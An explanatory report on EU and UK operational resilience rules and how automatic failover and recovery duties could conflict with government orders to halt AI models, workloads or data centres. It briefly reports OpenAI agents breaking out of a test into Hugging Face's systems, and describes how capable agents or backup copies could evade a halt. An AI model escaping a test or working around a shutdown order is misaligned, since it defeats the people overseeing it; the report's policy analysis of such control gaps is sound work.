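# Operational resilience regulation and emergency orders to halt computing

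## What is operational resilience regulation, and how could it clash with an order to halt computing?

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep delivering its essential services through a disruption, or to restore them quickly when they fail. It has become a legal duty for banks, insurers and payment companies. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025, UK regulators enforce their own rules, and other laws place similar duties on critical infrastructure outside finance. These laws push firms to duplicate their computer systems and to restore a lost system within a planned time.

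Governments are debating halt orders, which are binding instructions from a public authority to stop an AI system, a computing workload or a data centre. A group of British MPs proposed such a power in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) covers an Australian bill with a similar aim, which had not become law by November. Any such order would apply to firms that have built their systems to restart elsewhere whenever they stop.

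### A payment service in two regions

Suppose a company processes card payments for shops. Its software runs in a cloud region near Dublin. A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company operates together in one area. The payment company also pays for a second copy of the software near Frankfurt, which receives a record of each Dublin payment within a few seconds. The Frankfurt copy provides redundancy, meaning that it can take over when the main system fails. It also provides geo-redundancy, which is redundancy at a distant site, because it is about a thousand kilometres away, where a flood or power cut in Ireland cannot affect it.

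A small monitoring program sends the Dublin system a test request every ten seconds. After three requests without a reply, it redirects the shops' payments to Frankfurt. This switch from a failed system to its spare is called failover, and here it happens without anyone at the company deciding to do it. The company has also set a recovery time objective (RTO) of two hours, the longest time it plans to allow between the loss of a system and its return. Automatic failover should take a minute or two, and the rest of the two hours gives engineers time to move the service by hand if failover goes wrong.

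When the Dublin site goes down, the last few seconds of payments may not yet have reached Frankfurt. The company could avoid losing them by confirming each payment only after both sites have recorded it, but every shopper would then wait for a signal to travel to Frankfurt and back, and that delay limits how far apart the two sites can be.

The monitoring program detects only missing replies, so it triggers the same failover whether the cause is a fire, a broken cable, a software fault or a government order.

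### How continuity became a duty

Business continuity planning predates the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attacks changed what regulators expected of it. *Sound Practices to Strengthen the Resilience of the U.S. Financial System* (2003), a joint paper by the Federal Reserve and the US supervisors of national banks (the OCC) and securities markets (the SEC), dealt with the firms that clear and settle trades on the wholesale markets. The agencies feared that if one such firm could not pay what it owed by the end of the day, the firms waiting for its money could not pay either. They wanted the core clearing and settlement organisations to aim to resume work within two hours of an event. Other firms with a significant share of a market, roughly five per cent of its value or more, were to aim for four hours and in any case recover within the same business day.

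The agencies also wanted back-up sites far enough from the main site to escape the same risks, and on different power, water, transport and telecommunications, but they set no minimum distance. Their recovery times were goals to plan and test against, not hard deadlines. They left out retail services, so the paper would not have covered the Dublin company's shop payments. In a footnote, the agencies wrote that the aim of a recovery plan is the recovery of an activity or function, "not the recovery of a disabled facility or system", and this idea has lasted.

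In Britain, the pressure for regulation came from failures inside the banks. In April 2018, a botched upgrade at the bank TSB left up to 1.9 million customers unable to reach their accounts, according to Choose's *MPs criticise IT failures at banks in new report*. Three months later, the Bank of England published a discussion paper, *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (2018), with the PRA, which regulates the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. They wanted boards to assume that individual systems will fail and to plan how to keep business services running. They observed that a bank might be choosing which computers to replace by their age or the cost of an upgrade, when the service each one supports was a better guide. They also noted that a firm may see a disruption as manageable when its regulators see it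 as harmful, which is much of the case for imposing a standard from outside.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee accepted in October 2019 that uninterrupted banking was not achievable, but it held that nobody should tolerate prolonged failures, according to SCL's *Disruption and consumer harm arising from IT failures* (2019). Nine banks and building societies later reported to the committee at least 158 failures between January 2023 and February 2025, with 803 hours of outage, or about five hours per failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025). ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, said the two most common causes in the banks' replies were problems with outside suppliers and planned changes to systems. A spare site a thousand kilometres away gives little protection against either, because both sites fail together if they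 run the same faulty upgrade or rely on the same supplier.

Cloud computing added to this worry. The Treasury Committee's inquiry had already treated cloud services as a potential risk to the whole financial system. A cloud company makes geo-redundancy cheap, since a customer can rent space in two regions with a few commands, but both regions then depend on one supplier. The Dublin company is protected against an Irish flood but not against a fault, or an order, that reaches the cloud company's whole network. Commenters on the American paper had made a similar complaint two decades earlier, when many firms rented emergency space from a few recovery facilities.

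### Whether a service survives, and whether a system should run

AI has added a layer to these dependencies. Around three quarters of UK financial firms were already using it by late 2024, according to a regulators' survey cited in *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026). Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that two bodies of regulation now apply to such firms and have hardly been connected. Regulators of trustworthy AI examine whether the model or system is, in Shelby's words, "fit to be relied upon", and they count harm, bias, opacity or forbidden use as failure. Resilience supervisors examine whether the service survives when the system is unfit, and they count it as a failure if the service is unavailable or does not recover.

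Suppose the Dublin company uses an outside developer's AI model to check every payment for fraud before it goes through. An AI regulator who judged the model dangerous would want it shut off even if payments were running smoothly, while a resilience supervisor would want payments to continue with or without the model.

People who worry about catastrophic risk want regulators to act on less evidence than most rules require. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) relies on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty when delay could lead to irreversible harm. The paper concerns human extinction and states' duties under international law, not disruptions to services such as shop payments. But an authority that applied the same reasoning would order a halt to computing because of a possible harm, and the halt would immediately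 cause a certain outage. The authority and the resilience supervisor could both be acting sensibly, even though one wanted the firm to stop computing and the other wanted it to keep its services running.

Shelby regards the two approaches as complementary in principle, and they are, so long as the firm has a fallback, meaning another way of delivering the service, such as an older model, another supplier or manual work. Shelby sorts AI components into three kinds. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort. It is degradable if the service can drop back to a reduced path, such as fixed rules or human staff. It is irreducible if it has no viable fallback, so the service fails when it does. One of Shelby's examples is a payments firm that replaces its transaction-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules.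 Shelby also warns that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control"; a manual process is no help once the people who knew how to run it have left.

Shelby writes about failing suppliers, not government orders, but a firm that loses a model to an order is in the same position as one that loses it to a supplier's bankruptcy. Shelby uses stylised cases and does not count how many real dependencies are irreducible.

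### What an authority may order to stop

An authority may aim a halt order at a model, a workload, an operator, or a data centre or cloud region. Whether the order conflicts with a duty of continuity depends heavily on the target.

An order to halt a model applies to every copy of it. If an authority halts the fraud model, failing over to Frankfurt does not help the payment company, because the software there calls the same model. Similarly, a faulty upgrade installed at both sites would make both fail. The company can comply with both the order and the resilience rules if it can screen payments without that model.

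The US government has already issued an order similar to a halt. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the government directed Anthropic, the AI developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It finished restoring them on 1 July, after training a new safeguard. The order was on its face an export control, and it restricted access to the models but did not forbid running them. For a customer abroad, though, the effect was the same as a halt.

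A workload is a particular job running on computers, such as one firm's batch of AI agents, as distinct from the model behind them. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that a model by itself only produces output. To send an email, it needs a separate program with access to the account. That program is ordinary software, and an authority can have it stopped by ordinary means, such as revoking its password or cutting its connection.

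Engineers also duplicate ordinary software. If a spare copy of the program in Frankfurt holds its own password, the job resumes there. Perez warns that "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere". The warning is mainly about capable agents, which may work around an attempt to halt them, but ordinary failover to a backup can have the same result. Even finding the workload can be difficult. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, no authority could have identified whose workload to halt.

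An order against an operator binds a company or a person, and its effect depends on who that is. If it binds the developer of the fraud model, the payment company is still free to switch to a competitor's model. If it binds the payment company, restarting in Frankfurt would be as unlawful as continuing in Dublin, and the shops would need another payment processor. Other firms with a copy of the halted firm's model may keep running it, so such an order achieves least when the model is widely available.

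An order to shut down a data centre or a region is the bluntest kind, since it takes down every service there, most of them unconnected to the danger. Resilience planners have also prepared best for this kind of order, because monitoring software detects the same sort of outage that a flood would cause. Payments move to a backup site, in Frankfurt for example, as they should. If the dangerous AI system also has a backup there, it moves too, and the order fails to stop it.

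Cutting a data centre's grid power does not always shut it down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. It also lists the difficulty of locating an AI agent among the reasons an order to cut power might fail.

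### When restoring a service undoes the order

A duty to restore a service may oblige a firm to restart elsewhere the computing that an authority has just stopped. The conflict arises only where the service cannot run without that computing. Since regulators want firms to recover activities, not particular machines, a payment company that can fall back on fixed rules has no reason under resilience rules to bring the fraud model back. A company that has scrapped its fixed rules has to choose between running the model in Frankfurt in breach of the order, letting payments through unscreened, and stopping payments and missing its recovery time.

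The choice gets harder the longer a halt lasts. Firms plan to recover within hours, and the banks' failures lasted about five hours on average, but Anthropic's models were not fully back for nearly three weeks. Staff who can check suspicious payments by hand for an afternoon may not be able to do it for a month, so a fallback that passes an ordinary test can still fail during a long halt.

The firm with the duty to restore service may also not be the one that receives the order. Suppose an authority tells the cloud company to shut down its Dublin region because of an AI workload there, but nobody tells the payment company. After three missing replies, the payment company's monitoring program moves everything to Frankfurt, including the fraud model. If that model was the workload the authority wanted to stop, it will be running again before anyone at the payment company has read the order.

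## What does the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act require firms to duplicate and keep running?

DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), binds firms directly in every member state because it is a regulation. It covers twenty kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies, stock exchanges, fund managers and crypto-asset companies. The Union has about 22,000 financial firms, according to the preamble.

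DORA also covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT), but its duties to keep spare systems and recover from failures fall on "financial entities", a term it defines to exclude these suppliers. The cloud company that hosts the Dublin payment service therefore has no duty under these articles to run a second region. If the payment company needs one, it has to arrange and pay for it.

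DORA binds the Dublin company if it holds a licence as a payment institution. A company that only processes payment messages for other firms may fall outside. The legislators acknowledged in the preamble that the EU had no harmonised regime yet for payment systems and processing entities, and suggested that member states draw on DORA in the meantime. The rest of this section covers the case where the Dublin company has the licence.

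DORA's requirements are lighter for small firms. Microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million) only have to assess whether they need spare capacity. Small pension funds, small independent investment firms and some exempted payment companies follow simplified rules, which still require backups and tested continuity plans. The smallest insurers are exempt from DORA altogether. For all other firms, Article 4 scales the duties to size and risk, so a regional savings bank does not have to build the same systems as a global bank.

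### Spare capacity and distant sites

The main duty to duplicate is in one sentence of Article 12, which requires firms other than microenterprises to maintain "redundant ICT capacities" with resources and functions "adequate to ensure business needs". The sentence does not specify how many sites a firm needs or how far apart they must be, and it does not require the spare capacity to match the main system.

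Article 11 requires a firm to work out its business needs through a business impact analysis. The firm estimates how a severe disruption would affect each of its functions, financially and otherwise, and traces the suppliers and data that each function depends on. It then has to design its systems to match the analysis, and in particular to ensure adequate redundancy of all critical components. The Dublin company might find that shops lose sales within minutes when card payments stop, but that sending monthly statements two days late does little harm. It would keep a running spare of its payment system, while a nightly backup could be enough for the statements.

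A firm can use a backup only if it has a machine to load it on. Article 12 requires firms to decide which data to back up and how often, and to test restoration periodically. A firm that restores data on its own systems must use systems physically and logically separate from the original ones, and must protect them from intrusion and corruption. Firms must also check the restored data before relying on it. Activating a backup must not endanger the security of the firm's systems or data.

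Each function also needs a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective, which is the longest stretch of recent data the firm plans to lose. For the Dublin company these are two hours and a few seconds of payments. Under DORA, a payment company sets both figures itself, taking into account whether the function is "critical or important", meaning that its disruption would materially damage the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with its licence. But the objectives must ensure that the firm meets its agreed service levels even in extreme scenarios.

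Article 12 of DORA expressly requires only central securities depositories, which keep the central record of who owns shares and bonds, to have a second processing site at a geographical distance from the main one. The site must be far enough away to have a "distinct risk profile", so that an event that disables the main site does not reach it. People often describe DORA as requiring every bank to keep a copy of its systems in a distant region, but the text does not support this. If the general duty of redundancy already required distant sites, the legislators would hardly have needed a separate paragraph for depositories. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which fills in DORA's technical detail, extends a similar requirement to clearing houses but not to banks.

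The delegated regulation obliges firms to plan for the total failure of a data centre, natural disasters and widespread power cuts. A bank with everything in one building will struggle to recover from any of these within hours, so in practice a large bank probably needs a second site, and its supervisor will probably question it if it has none. The bank still chooses how far away that site is, and it can rent the spare capacity from a supplier or let less urgent functions wait. A spare site across town may be enough after a fire but useless in a regional power cut, and the bank has to judge which of these its business can tolerate.

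The Dublin company's copy in Frankfurt therefore goes beyond what DORA expressly requires. A company that restarted a halted system in another country could not easily argue that DORA had obliged it to keep a copy there.

### Two hours for clearing houses and exchanges

The firms at the centre of the securities markets have stricter rules. A clearing house, or central counterparty in EU law, stands between the buyer and the seller of a security and completes the trade if one of them defaults. DORA and the delegated regulation together set these minimum requirements for critical systems:

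| Kind of firm | Distant second site | Time to recover | Data it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, insurer or payment company | No express duty | The firm's own objective | The firm's own objective |
| Stock exchange or other trading venue | No express duty | Within or close to two hours | Close to none |
| Central securities depository | Yes | Two hours at most | The firm's own objective |
| Clearing house | Yes | Two hours at most | None; it must be able to recover all transactions |

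The two-hour recovery limit is law in the EU, whereas in 2003 it was the American agencies' goal. The European Commission based the limit on requirements these firms already faced under earlier EU legislation, so it was not a new burden when DORA took effect.

Clearing houses have the hardest task. Their second processing site must be able to do everything the main site does, and their staff need access to a second office. If the two sites share too many risks, the clearing house must consider a third. It must also recover every transaction that was open when the disruption began. Avoiding data loss is easier when the sites are close together, but DORA requires distance between them. A clearing house can ease this problem by rebuilding missing records from its members' copies, and DORA provides for checks when firms reconstruct data from outside parties.

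Two hours also leaves little time to find out why a system has stopped. If a public authority ordered the stop, the clearing house would have to learn of the order and work out whether it covers the second site, while its engineers were already trying to start that site.

### Yearly tests, and a scenario missing from the list

Because an untested spare system may not work, Article 11 requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to the systems behind critical or important functions. Except in microenterprises, the tests must include a switchover from the main system to the spare. Under the delegated regulation, the tests should challenge the assumptions behind the plans. They must show that critical functions can run on the spare "for a sufficient period of time" and that the firm can then return to normal.

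The delegated regulation does not specify how long a sufficient period is. A bank could reasonably decide that testing its backup over a weekend is enough, but it would learn little about coping with an absence as long as that of Anthropic's models. Recovery plans must include both short-term and long-term options, but the rules let each firm decide how long the long term is.

Firms must take nine kinds of scenario into account in their recovery plans:

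- cyber-attacks, including a switchover to spare systems
- the serious deterioration or failure of an important function, including through a supplier's insolvency or "other failures"
- the loss of premises or data centres
- a substantial failure of equipment or communications
- the absence of essential staff
- climate events, natural disasters, pandemics and physical attacks
- attacks by insiders
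- political and social instability, including in the supplier's country
- widespread power cuts

The list does not include a public authority stopping a supplier. The entries on suppliers' failures and on political instability come closest, and a separate provision on testing mentions "political risks" in a supplier's country. A European bank that lost access to Anthropic's models through the American directive of June 2026 could fit that loss under any of these. An order from an authority in the bank's own country fits less easily, since few people would call a regulator's lawful decision political instability. It could still count as a supplier's failure if the order stopped the supplier.

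The Commission called its list a starting point, and firms must base their scenarios on current threats and earlier disruptions. A supervisor could therefore ask a bank that depends on an American AI model why its plans contain nothing like the June directive, though no rule requires the supervisor to ask.

In all nine scenarios, the firm is legally free to turn on its spare. None has the firm practise leaving a working spare off, as it would have to if a halt order covered both copies. The delegated regulation requires recovery plans to specify the conditions that activate and deactivate them, along with any exceptions, and a firm could list a halt order as an exception. The Dublin company's monitoring program would then need some way to detect the order.

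### Being able to leave a supplier

Under Article 28, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations even when another company runs its systems. The firm must have an exit strategy for any ICT service that supports a critical or important function. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. The exit should not disrupt the business or harm the quality of service to clients. The firm also needs contingency measures in case the supplier fails before an orderly exit is possible.

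These duties probably cover AI models. DORA defines ICT services broadly, as digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis through ICT systems, and a fraud model that the Dublin company uses over the internet seems to fit. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, a legal briefing on a statement that the EU's financial authorities issued on 31 July 2026, likewise treats suppliers of frontier AI models as possible providers of ICT services. The statement set out how the authorities expect financial firms to manage the risks from such models, especially cyber risks. It imposed no new legal duties on the AI suppliers, but according to the briefing, they should expect more demanding questions and contract terms from their financial customers.

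If the model does support a critical function and is irreducible in Shelby's sense, the payment company has a legal problem before any authority orders a halt, because Article 28 requires it to have identified alternative solutions and it has none. This requirement does more than any other part of DORA to prevent a conflict with a halt order, because a firm that can do without a supplier can keep running when that supplier has to stop.

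Article 30 requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. A supplier under a halt order cannot lawfully do that, so the customer must immediately use its contingency measures.

Article 30 also applies to the payment company that hears nothing when an authority shuts down its cloud region. The contract must oblige the supplier to notify its customer of any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service, which includes a halt order. The notice may still come too late, because the monitoring program will switch to Frankfurt before the cloud company's lawyers can send it.

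Under Article 29, a firm that plans to sign a contract for a critical service must first consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same supplier, or closely connected ones, for other critical services. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. If the supplier is established outside the EU, the firm must also consider how effectively the law is enforced in that country. Article 29 does not forbid the firm from signing the contract. Another provision allows firms to adopt a strategy of using several suppliers but does not require it.

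The Dublin company may therefore keep both of its copies with one cloud company, provided that it has considered the risk. This is defensible for a single firm because running the service on two companies' clouds costs more and gives engineers more chances to make mistakes. It works less well for the financial system as a whole. If a thousand firms each sensibly pick the same cloud company, a fault or an order that stops that company stops all of them, and no firm's own assessment would have revealed the problem.

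### Overseeing the largest suppliers

DORA deals with this shared dependence by putting the most important suppliers under direct EU oversight as critical ICT third-party providers (CTPPs). The EU authorities for banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA), and securities markets (ESMA) choose them jointly. They assess how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

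ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities made the first selection of critical providers. They used the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires financial firms to keep, assessed the suppliers with national supervisors, and gave those they judged critical a chance to object. They published the result on 18 November 2025.

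ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains nineteen companies. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle and IBM. The data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion are also listed, as are the telecoms companies Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange. The others include the data providers Bloomberg and LSEG, the software company SAP and several large IT contractors. The list therefore includes many providers of the infrastructure on which AI systems run, meaning cloud, data-centre, hosting and network services.

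The 2025 list contains no company whose main business is developing AI models. Google and Microsoft develop models, but the list names their cloud subsidiaries. DORA requires a yearly update. The 2025 list still appeared to be current on 2 December 2026, when CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on it. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later".

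European financial firms may use a critical non-EU supplier only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within twelve months of being designated critical. A designated American AI developer that refused to do so would lose its European financial customers, although those customers would have a year's warning.

One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each critical supplier, usually the one whose sector accounts for most of the assets of the supplier's financial customers. It examines the supplier's security, continuity plans and data-centre safeguards, and it can demand documents and inspect premises. It can also make recommendations, for example on avoiding single points of failure, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't.

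The Lead Overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. It can publicise an inadequate explanation, and national supervisors can then press the supplier's customers to deal with the risk, as a last resort by making them suspend the service. It can fine a supplier only for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report on what it has done. These fines accrue daily for up to six months, at up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover. The most a supplier could owe from one decision is therefore a little under two days' turnover, or about half a per cent of a year's.

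So the oversight gives a cloud company good reasons to strengthen its services, but it does not extend the financial firms' duty of redundancy to the company. In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours, according to CNA. Both companies had been on the list for about a year.

### What a breach costs, and whether going offline is one

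Under Article 50 of DORA, each member state sets its own penalties for financial firms. These must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but there is no EU-wide scale of fines, so the same failing may cost a bank more in one country than in another. National supervisors must at least be able to order a firm to end a breach, take financial or other measures to make it comply, and name it publicly. They can also penalise the directors and managers responsible, and member states may add criminal penalties.

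When supervisors set a penalty, they consider whether the firm acted deliberately or negligently, how far it was responsible, and what other people lost. A firm that went offline because it obeyed a halt order would have a strong case on the first two, but a much weaker one if it went offline because it had never arranged the fallback that Article 28 requires.

For most firms, these duties require the ability to recover from an outage, with the spare capacity, plans and tests to support it, rather than absolute uptime. Article 12 is about restoring systems with "minimum downtime", which allows for some downtime, and a recovery time objective is a plan for coping with an outage. A bank whose systems fail for an hour and recover as planned has not broken DORA just because they failed. Missing its own recovery objective would not necessarily break DORA either, but it would give the bank's supervisor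 good reason to ask whether the bank had the ability to recover that it claimed.

The wording is stricter for data reporting service providers, which handle reports of securities trades. They must have the resources and backup facilities to maintain their services "at all times". This is still a duty to have adequate means, so a provider with good backups could argue after an outage that it had complied.

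The rule for clearing houses is harder to satisfy. Besides meeting the two-hour limit, they must complete their end-of-day procedures and payments on time "in all circumstances", and the European Commission made no exception for an order from a public authority. A clearing house that lost both its sites to a halt order would miss the deadline however much it had spent on redundancy. It would need a defence from outside the continuity rules, perhaps the DORA clause that preserves member states' responsibility for national security.

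## What do the UK's operational resilience rules require, and when may a service stay down?

British regulators require each firm to decide how long its customers and the financial system could bear the loss of a service, and to make sure it can restore the service within that time. They have also described when a firm should leave a service off even though it could restore it.

A bank must follow both the FCA's rules, set out in the rulebook chapter *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, and the PRA's rules, which cover banks and insurers. The main commentary on the PRA's rules is its *Operational resilience* (2021), also known as SS1/21. Both sets of rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and the PRA gave firms until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits.

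The FCA's chapter also covers payment companies, but not firms whose registered office is outside the UK. It would therefore apply to the Dublin company only through a British subsidiary, so the example here is a bank.

### Four steps, worked through for one bank

Suppose a medium-sized bank in Leeds sends 600,000 customer payments on an ordinary day and 900,000 on each of the two busiest days of the month. It uses an outside developer's AI model to check payments for fraud.

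The bank first identifies its important business services, which are those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system. The FCA wants firms to consider how many clients use a service, how vulnerable they are, how urgently they need it and whether they could get it elsewhere. Sending payments clearly qualifies. The PRA expects a fairly short list of services to people outside the firm, which excludes internal functions such as payroll. The firm covers an internal function in its mapping and testing if an important service depends on it. The fraud model would not be on the list either, because it is not a service the bank provides to customers. The bank has to protect the payment service, and it may replace the model with anything that can do the same work.

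Next, the bank sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the maximum tolerable disruption and must include a length of time. The PRA suggests imagining an outage of a certain length, judging the damage, and repeating this with longer outages until the damage becomes a real risk. Firms should ignore the outage's cause and likelihood. If the bank can tolerate twelve hours without payments, the limit is twelve hours whether a fire or a halt order stopped them.

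The bank needs one limit for the FCA, based on harm to clients and markets, and another for the PRA, based on the bank's own soundness. Under the PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements*, the largest banks, which regulators class as systemically important, must also consider the stability of the UK financial system. The Leeds bank decides that customers would suffer serious harm after 12 hours, because rents and wages would go unpaid, and that the bank itself would be in danger after 36 hours. It can work to the shorter limit as long as it has considered both. It also sets a limit of 50,000 payments waiting at the end of any day.

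The third step is mapping, in which the bank documents the people, processes, technology, facilities and information it needs to send a payment, including what suppliers provide. No payment leaves until the fraud check clears it, so the map includes the fraud model and the staff who review suspicious payments.

Finally, the bank tests whether it could stay within its limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. One of its tests removes the fraud model. The bank falls back on fixed rules, which are cruder and hold back 4 per cent of payments, or 24,000 on an ordinary day. Staff can clear 6,000 a day, so the queue grows by 18,000:

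| | First evening | Second evening | Third evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments waiting, ordinary days | 18,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Payments waiting, if the model stops on the first of the two busiest days | 30,000 | 60,000 | 78,000 |

The service as a whole never stops, so the bank stays within its twelve-hour limit. It still exceeds its volume limit on the third evening, or on the second if the model stops at the busiest time. A one-day test would not have revealed this. The PRA suggests making tests harder by keeping a resource unavailable for longer.

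The bank then has to fix the weakness. It could train four times as many reviewers, which is expensive, or keep an older fraud model ready. If the older model flagged only 1 per cent of payments, it would hold back 6,000 on an ordinary day, which staff could clear. The older model helps only if a halt order would not cover it too.

The FCA's suggested scenarios include the loss of a supplier's critical services and the loss of underlying technology. They do not mention a government order, but a bank that tests for the loss of a supplier learns much the same thing whatever the cause. The PRA accepts that firms cannot stay within their limits in every scenario, for example when the power or telecommunications they rely on fail, but it wants them to test such scenarios anyway. The board must judge whether failure would be acceptable and be able to explain its reasoning to supervisors.

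### How the British method differs from DORA

These rules do not tell the Leeds bank to keep a second data centre or to switch over to a spare system every year. The PRA mentions recovery time objectives only as one requirement a firm might set for its own systems to stay within its tolerance. A bank could meet the British standard without a second copy of anything, by using manual work, a different supplier or an older model.

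The FCA did not intend its operational resilience rules to replace existing requirements on business continuity, according to the policy statement that accompanied them, *Operational resilience* (2021). Payment service providers, for example, should still take account of European guidelines on technology and security risk.

The British duty is stricter than DORA's in one respect. A recovery objective under DORA is a planning figure, whereas a British firm "must ensure it can remain within its impact tolerance". The duty is weakened by letting the firm choose that tolerance, since a bank that sets a three-day limit will find the duty easy to meet. The firm must justify its choice in a written record and keep each version for at least six years. The FCA can tell the firm that it disagrees and, if talks fail, use its statutory powers to require specific steps.

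### When a bank should leave a service off

The duty to be able to stay within tolerance is in SYSC 15A.2.9R, and the exception is in the next paragraph, 15A.2.10G. In the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2024), a numbered edition of the chapter, R marks a binding rule and G marks guidance. The exception therefore explains how the FCA reads the rule but does not change it.

The FCA advises that a firm should "generally not" stay within its impact tolerance if doing so would breach another regulatory obligation, conflict with the proper exercise of a discretion the firm has under a rule, or increase the risk of harm to its clients, the UK financial system or the orderly operation of the markets. The PRA takes a similar view in its commentary. Continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for example when a bank can no longer trust the data behind the service, and the PRA does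 not want impact tolerances to force firms into "inappropriate actions".

If an authority forbids the Leeds bank to run its fraud model, the bank may have scrapped its fixed rules but still have a working copy of the model at a second site. Starting that copy would restore payments within twelve hours but break the order. The guidance fits this case closely, and the bank should leave the copy off. The binding rule also allows this, since it requires the bank to be *able* to stay within tolerance but does not require it to use that ability every time.

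The FCA's chapter does not define "regulatory obligation". An order from the FCA or the PRA would surely count. An order from a minister under a law unrelated to finance probably would too, because a financial regulator is very unlikely to penalise a bank for refusing to break the law. An informal request from a security agency creates no obligation, so the bank would have to argue that restarting would cause harm. The guidance covers only harm to the firm's clients and to the financial system, so the bank could not easily rely on it if the model was helping someone to attack hospitals.

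The exception may not apply if the order binds only the model's developer. The bank would have no excuse for leaving payments off unless switching to a competitor's model was unsafe.

The exception also does not excuse poor preparation. As under DORA, a bank with no fallback has a legal problem before any order arrives. It is probably already in breach of the British rule if losing the model is a severe but plausible scenario. A bank would struggle to call that scenario implausible after the American directive of June 2026 interrupted access to Anthropic's models. The PRA also holds a bank responsible when a supplier, such as the model's developer, causes it to exceed its tolerance.

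The FCA allows a firm to resume a degraded service where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of waiting for a complete repair. For example, a firm could run on fixed rules while its queue grows. Releasing payments without a fraud check is harder to defend, because the PRA considers a service outside tolerance if it is available but lacks integrity, and unchecked payments could also harm clients.

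Even when a firm has a good reason for exceeding its tolerance, the FCA expects the firm to notify it of the failure, and the firm must give clear and timely information to the people affected.

### Binding relief in an emergency

Both regulators also have a binding rule on emergencies. Under the FCA's *GEN 1.3 Emergency*, a firm does not break an FCA rule if an emergency outside its control makes it impracticable to comply and the firm could not have avoided the emergency by taking all reasonable steps. The PRA's *Emergency* gives the same relief from PRA rules.

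The relief lasts only while the consequences of the emergency continue and the firm can show that it is taking all practicable steps to deal with them, to comply and to limit its clients' losses. The firm must also notify the regulator as soon as practicable. The FCA considers a step impracticable if it would involve "unreasonable lengths".

Whether a halt order qualifies depends partly on whether the emergency is the order itself or the collapse of the payment service. The Leeds bank could hardly have avoided the order, but it could have avoided the collapse by keeping a fallback. A regulator investigating a bank without a fallback would probably treat the collapse as the emergency. The wording also fits a sudden order better than one the bank has expected for months.

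The FCA's relief covers only its rules, so the FCA can still restrict a firm's licence, for instance if the firm no longer meets the basic conditions for holding it.

### The people who answer for the decision

British regulators want a named person to be responsible for operational resilience. In a large bank this is usually the chief operations officer, a post the regulators call Senior Management Function 24. The PRA expects this person to be responsible overall for carrying out the resilience policies and to report on them to the board. A bank may split the post among up to three people if that reflects how it works. The board must approve the list of important services, the tolerances and the written self-assessment, and review them regularly.

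If a halt order arrives at night, the operations chief may have only a few hours to decide whether the order covers the spare copy, and the twelve-hour limit is a strong reason to switch that copy on. The PRA expects firms to consider in advance when they would decide not to resume a service on time. An operations chief whose board has already approved a plan for a halt order can follow it, instead of having to make a legal judgement during an outage and defend it afterwards.

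### Oversight of the largest suppliers

The Leeds bank can map its own suppliers but cannot see how many other banks depend on them. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 addresses this by allowing the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party (CTP). The Treasury must be satisfied that a failure at the supplier could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' joint guidance for CTPs is the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), known as SS6/24.

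HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) lists the first four, designated from 13 July 2026:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

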